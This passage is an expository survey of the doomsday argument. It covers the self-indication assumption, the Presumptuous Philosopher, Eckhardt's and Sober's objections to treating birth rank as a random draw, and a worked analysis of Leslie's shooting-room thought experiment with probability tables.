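Bostrom named the assumption, calling it a "Self-Indication axiom" in 1996 and later the self-indication assumption. It is the view that, other things being equal, your own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In its exact form, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers on that hypothesis, as Page's Assumption 2 does.

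Olum gave it a full defence in 2000. He imagines God creating people in numbered rooms, ten if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie's reasoning makes heads 99 per cent probable, and Olum's makes it 50 per cent. Olum then describes two ordinary experiments. If an experimenter fills the rooms at random from a large pool of volunteers, the probability of heads is 50 per cent, because you were much more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails. If she guaranteed you a place whichever way the coin fell, the probability is 99 per cent.

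Olum argues that birth resembles the random selection. The experimenter can guarantee places to at most ten people, because only ten take part if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand participants had no guarantee, so they cannot reason as someone with a guarantee does. But everyone God creates is in the same position. Leslie refuses to imagine a pool of unborn people, but on Olum's account he must then treat his own existence as guaranteed, which is no less strange.

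Olum also finds an odd jump in Leslie's position. Suppose tails would produce ten billion people and heads would produce fewer. Before anyone looks at a room number, Leslie's probability for heads is one half even if heads would produce only one person, but zero if it would produce nobody. If each outcome is weighted by the number of people it would produce, the probability falls smoothly to zero as the number for heads shrinks. Bostrom accepts the jump as correct because, in his view, your existence counts only against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers at all.

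Bostrom's main argument against the self-indication assumption is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe to two, which they consider equally plausible. One predicts a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely. The philosopher reaches this conclusion just by applying the self-indication assumption. No doomsday shift cancels the assumption's effect here, since nobody knows their birth rank among all the observers in the universe. The assumption would even make it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, provided that this had a nonzero probability to begin with.

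Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories are equally plausible beforehand. He adds that a theory might deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the larger universe's advantage. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, objects that this changes the example, in which the physicists are indifferent between the theories.

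Monton tries to keep the assumption without siding with the philosopher. He says a birth rank is only one example of a property that equally many people would have on either theory. Another is being alone at 323 Main Street in Lexington, Kentucky, during a particular minute. You know some such fact about yourself, so the doomsday shift applies and cancels the factor of a trillion. But this requires both theories to make it equally probable that anyone is at such an address. The probabilities may well differ, because a universe a trillion times larger has far more room for a place exactly like Lexington.

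Leslie gave an example closer to ordinary science. Suppose a theory says that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and astronomers then discover that the sun is at that distance. A rival theory with planets everywhere predicts many more observers, so the self-indication assumption heavily favours the rival at the start. The discovery looks like a striking success for the first theory, but it only returns the two theories to their relative probabilities before that weighting. Olum accepts this result too, though he admits that it is quite counterintuitive.

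Rejecting the assumption while keeping Leslie's reasoning also has consequences that look paradoxical. Olum adapts an example of Bostrom's in which a nearby star has a 90 per cent chance of exploding and doing great damage without killing everyone. Humanity resolves to colonise space if and only if the star explodes. If colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand, our early birth rank reduces the chance of an explosion to about 1 per cent. The resolution appears to protect us from the star, and would do so even if the star had already exploded and its light had yet to reach us. Bostrom thinks such results are less paradoxical than they look, but he accepts neither the self-indication assumption nor the doomsday argument, which he considers inconclusive for other reasons.

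The issue was still open in 2026. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats a person's existence and all their details, including their birth rank, as a single piece of evidence. It describes the rank as "slightly informative" about the total number of humans, because the two numbers share a common scale, which is a weaker claim than Leslie's. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports the same kind of weighting in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Dieks had compared with the doomsday argument in 2007. An experimenter wakes Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory in between, and asks her each time how probable heads is. The paper defends the answer one third, which Beauty gets by weighting each outcome by its number of awakenings.

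*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies the self-indication assumption to life elsewhere. The assumption favours a crowded universe. Astronomers have found no other civilisations, though they have searched only a small part of the possibilities. Someone who accepts the assumption therefore has to suppose that something keeps the number of observers down. The paper treats this as tacit support for its own proposal that a destructive "infection" suppresses observers.

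## Is a birth rank like a random draw? Eckhardt, the shooting room and indeterminism, 1992 to 1994

In their objection, Dieks and Page give extra weight to a larger humanity but do not dispute the sampling premise. William Eckhardt, who had abandoned a doctorate in mathematics to become a commodities trader, attacked that premise in "Probability Theory and the Doomsday Argument", published in *Mind* in July 1993. He calls the premise the human randomness assumption and thinks it is false because nothing random determines a birth rank.

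### Tokens and urns

Any ball could come out of a well-shaken urn, but a person's birth rank follows from their date of birth. In his fuller statement, *A Shooting-Room View of Doomsday*, Eckhardt (1997) replaces the urn with a machine that ejects consecutively numbered tokens, one a minute, and stops after either 50 or 100.

If you watch token 20 come out, you learn nothing about when the machine will stop, because token 20 appears after twenty minutes whether the machine makes 50 tokens or 100. If you instead wait until the machine has stopped and pick a token at random from the pile, drawing number 20 is evidence for the smaller pile, because you are twice as likely to draw it from a pile of 50 as from a pile of 100. The doomsday argument treats our birth ranks as if they were drawn from the finished pile. Eckhardt objects that the pile isn't finished, and asks how a random selection could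 give the right weight to people who have not been born.

Leslie answered with "Doom and Probabilities", three pages in the same volume of *Mind*. By then he had defended the argument against similar complaints several times. In *Anthropic Prediction*, he refers readers to "Bayes, Urns and Doomsday", to his 1992 article in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* and to earlier papers for his replies to objections, including the objection that nobody's birth date was picked at random. He continued the defence in 1994 with "Testing the Doomsday Argument".

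Leslie's best answer to the point about unborn people is an example in *The End of the World*. Experimenters plan to give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You receive an emerald and do not know which century you are in. If every recipient bets on the later century, 5,000 win and three lose, so you should bet that way too. This is good advice even for the first three, who bet before the other 5,000 are born.

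So you can reason as if you were a random member of a group even if its members do not all exist at the same time. But the experimenters have fixed both numbers in advance, and the recipients do not know the date. Eckhardt's machine differs in both respects. Leslie's natural reply is that we are tokens, not spectators. A spectator who watches from the start is bound to see token 20, whereas a conscious token might have been number 80, if there are that many. The dispute is then about whether a person might have had a different birth rank.

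### Does a random draw need a mechanism?

In 1990, Leslie had stated the premise as a default rule that, when "lacking evidence to the contrary", you should prefer to think of your position as fairly typical. One of his illustrations was an urn containing a ball with your name on it, which works the same way as the hat.

The philosopher of science Elliott Sober took up the objection to this comparison in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), where he allows urn models only if they represent a real chance process. Leslie had pointed out that statisticians use urns to model things that involve no urn. If Jim has had twenty car accidents and Mike none, although they drive equally often in the same city, you can ask how likely it is that twenty draws from an urn with one ball for each man would all produce Jim's. Sober replies that this urn represents drivers'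 propensities to crash, whereas nothing has a propensity to assign people to dates. Mark Greenberg makes the related point in the London Review of Books that our standard examples of randomness, such as dice and roulette wheels, are devices people built to produce it.

Sober's requirement seems too strict. Someone who has never looked up the millionth digit of pi can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten, though no chance process chose it. But without a chance process, Leslie has to choose what to treat as equally probable, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Gott's rule sets the median estimate of anything's future equal to its past. That gives humanity another 200,000 years if we count years, but less than 500 if we count births, because the next 60 billion people would be born in that time at roughly 130 million births a year. Leslie counts births because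 the anthropic principle is about observers, but Sober doesn't have to accept that reason.

Even with a literal random draw, the probabilities depend on the group drawn from. Bostrom describes four buildings, three with a hundred sleeping people each and one with three people, all on its lowest floors. An experimenter picks a building at random and wakes everyone in it. If an outsider then picks a name from among those who are awake, and that person is on the second floor, the probability that the building is a full one drops from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. If she instead picks from all 303 participants and the person is on the second floor, the probability that this person's building is full remains 75 per cent, since nine of the twelve people on the lowest three floors are in full buildings. The doomsday argument depends on the first kind of draw. Bostrom thought that someone who wakes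 up on the second floor should answer 75 per cent, at least if the experiment takes place on an Earth full of other people. Leslie agreed only if the experimenter repeats the experiment many times.

Rejecting the premise outright would also put other inferences in doubt. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* notes that cosmologists use the same idea to derive observable predictions from their models, and that Carter used it to argue that intelligent life was unlikely to evolve. A critic who wants to keep those inferences needs to explain why births are different. An online essay, *randomness and doomsday for weak agents*, suggests a possible difference. It imagines one agent who knows nothing about the universe except that she is human number 120 billion, and another who has production figures going back thousands of years and should extrapolate from them. Real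 people resemble the second agent. Leslie can include the extra knowledge in the prior, but the more we know, the less we can learn from a birth rank alone.

### Sober's clubs

Sober also argues that the premise makes false predictions. It implies that a person's expected position is in the middle of humanity's history, however long that lasts, so an earlier position should go with an earlier end. Since nobody can belong to several species, Sober compares organizations he has joined. He joined the American Numismatic Association as a child, then an orchestra, then a sailing club, and by 2003 he was a member of the American Philosophical Association. If all of these are equally old and still exist, then by Leslie's reasoning, according to Sober, the ones he joined first should tend to close first. He sees no such tendency, and says there would be one only if joining a club started something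 like a time bomb.

The test fails, because the premise does not predict this correlation. Let a club last for a total time $D$, and let $t$ be the time from its founding until you joined. If your joining time is like a random draw from the club's history, its probability density is $1/D$ for every $t$ up to $D$. For a club that still exists at its present age $T$, Bayes's rule then gives

$$p(D\mid t,\,D\ge T)\;\propto\;\frac{p(D)}{D}\qquad (D\ge T).$$

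The result does not depend on the joining time $t$. Among clubs of the same age that still exist, the premise predicts no link between when you joined and when they will close, which is what Sober thinks we would find. He required the clubs to exist now to exclude the trivial effect that a club cannot close before you join it, but that effect was the only source of the correlation. His first objection still stands, but he has not shown that experience contradicts Leslie.

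### The shooting room

Leslie himself supplied a harder case. One person enters a room, and someone throws two dice. On a double six, gunmen shoot everyone in the room. Otherwise the person leaves safely, ten new people enter, and the dice are thrown again. Each new group is ten times as large as the last, and the game ends at the first double six. The problem is to say how likely you are to die if you are in the room waiting for a throw.

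A double six has a probability of 1 in 36, or about 3 per cent. But consider everyone who ever enters. If the game ends with batch $k$, the share of entrants who die is

$$\frac{10^{k-1}}{1+10+\cdots+10^{k-1}}=\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-k}},$$

which is always more than 90 per cent. A person who reasons as if they were a random entrant should therefore expect to die. The game resembles Leslie's picture of human history, in which a growing population makes the last generations the largest.

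Leslie thought the right answer depends on whether the dice are deterministic. If they are, the result is already fixed, and you should expect to be among the 90 per cent who die. If they are radically indeterministic, there is no fact yet about whether your batch is the last, and you should bet on surviving at the ordinary odds. Eckhardt defended a 1 in 36 risk of death in either case. He thought our own position is like that of someone in the room, and that a generation's size does not increase the risk it faces.

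A shortened game shows where the 90 per cent comes from. It stops after two batches, and we assume that 1,296 games produce double sixes exactly as often as expected.

| Result | Games | People who enter | People who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double six on the first throw | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Double six on the second throw | 35 | 385 | 350 |
| No double six | 1,225 | 13,475 | 0 |
| All games | 1,296 | 13,896 | 386 |

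In the games that end in a shooting, 386 of the 421 entrants (92 per cent) die. Of all 13,896 entrants, 386 die, which is exactly 1 in 36. The 92 per cent figure applies to someone who already knows that their game ends in a shooting, which a person waiting for the throw does not know.

Without a limit on the number of batches, every game ends in a shooting with probability one, so the 90 per cent figure seems to apply to everyone. But the expected number of people in each batch is then about 9.7 times the number in the batch before, so the expected total is infinite. *The Dice Room, Human Extinction, and Consistency of Bayesian Probability Theory*, an online post about a version with a murderous kidnapper, identifies the mistake in the 90 per cent answer. That answer requires your probability of being in each batch to be ten times that for the batch before, for ever, and such probabilities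 cannot add up to one.

None of this depends on determinism. If the experimenters threw all the dice beforehand and locked the results in a safe, every number in the table would be the same. As Greenberg's article in the London Review of Books points out, what matters is whether you can predict the outcome from what you know, not whether it is already settled. Hanson (1996), in *Doomsday argument & Shooting Room*, came to accept 1 in 36 and thought Leslie was confused about why the case is a counterexample to the doomsday argument.

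Leslie could still dispute the table by counting games instead of people. If the game creates its players, as human history does, and you refuse to treat your existence as evidence for a bigger game, your chance of dying is about 5 per cent in the two-batch version and over 90 per cent in the unlimited version. This approach is consistent with his position on births, but it means expecting a double six from fair dice that nobody has thrown yet. His exception for indeterministic dice lets him avoid this conclusion only where the dice are truly random.

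### If the future is not yet settled

The same exception applies to humanity, since the comparison with a hat is weaker if the world is radically indeterministic. Even so, Leslie gives three reasons for thinking that the doomsday argument keeps some force:

- Some physicists still believe that the world is ultimately deterministic.
- Indeterminism may be unlikely to affect the outcome of a particular danger, such as the pollution crisis.
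- Anyone who calls a long future "highly probable" is already saying that chance events are unlikely to prevent it, so the argument still counts against that confidence.

The first reason became much weaker when Leslie came to think that the world is probably indeterministic. The second is plausible for dangers already under way, but less plausible for a future in which humans settle the galaxy. The third is the most interesting, and we can test it with Leslie's own figures.

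Let $q$ be the true chance that humanity ends by 2100. You may be unsure what $q$ is, but the event itself is still open. Using Leslie's likelihoods of 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent, the probability of finding yourself in the 1990s is

$$L(q)=0.10\,q+0.001\,(1-q).$$

Your birth rank can make a high value of $q$ more credible, but it cannot raise the risk above $q$, because on this view the outcome is still undecided. The revised probability of an early end is the average of $q$ after weighting each value by $L(q)$. All three starting points below give an early end a prior probability of 1 per cent.

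| What you believe about the true chance | Revised probability of an early end |
|---|---|
| It is certainly 1% | 1% |
| There is a 10% probability that it is 10%; otherwise it is zero | 5.5% |
| There is a 1% probability that it is 100%; otherwise it is zero | 50.3% |

The last row is Leslie's original result, which treats the outcome as settled one way or the other, like the contents of a hat. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* similarly attributes the urn version's pessimism to extreme priors about the true chance of doom.

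Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that humanity's chance of a long future is 99 per cent, and gives the remaining 10 per cent to a chance of 50 per cent. Overall, they give a long future a probability of 94 per cent, which the same adjustment lowers to 63 per cent. Given the sampling premise, Leslie's third reason therefore holds, since great confidence in a long future falls sharply, although a long future remains more likely than not. A person who somehow knew that the chance was 99 per cent would not have to change their mind, just as someone in the shooting room who knows the dice are fair can stay with 1 in 36, but nobody knows humanity's chances that well. Neither result would persuade Eckhardt, because $L(q)$ is already based on treating a birth rank as a random draw.

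Leslie kept this weaker version. In *Risking human extinction*, Leslie (1999) held that even an argument weakened to allow for indeterminism should make people revise their estimates of the threats. He was a little more cautious in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie, 2008), where he allowed that such reasoning may not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world.

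### Leslie's estimate in 1996

In February 1996, Leslie gave no calculation for raising his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from 5 to 40 per cent. He called the lower figure a "guesstimate" and based it on dangers including nuclear and biological war, the loss of the ozone layer and runaway greenhouse warming. The method used in the last table gives about the same increase if there is an 11 per cent probability that the true chance of extinction is 47 per cent and an 89 per cent probability that it is zero.

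Leslie was slightly more hopeful in the book that appeared the following month. *Apocalypse sooner or later*, the Times Higher Education review of the book, quotes him as inclined to put the probability of surviving the five centuries "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That leaves a 30 per cent risk, which requires shifting the odds from the same starting point by a factor of about 8 instead of 13.
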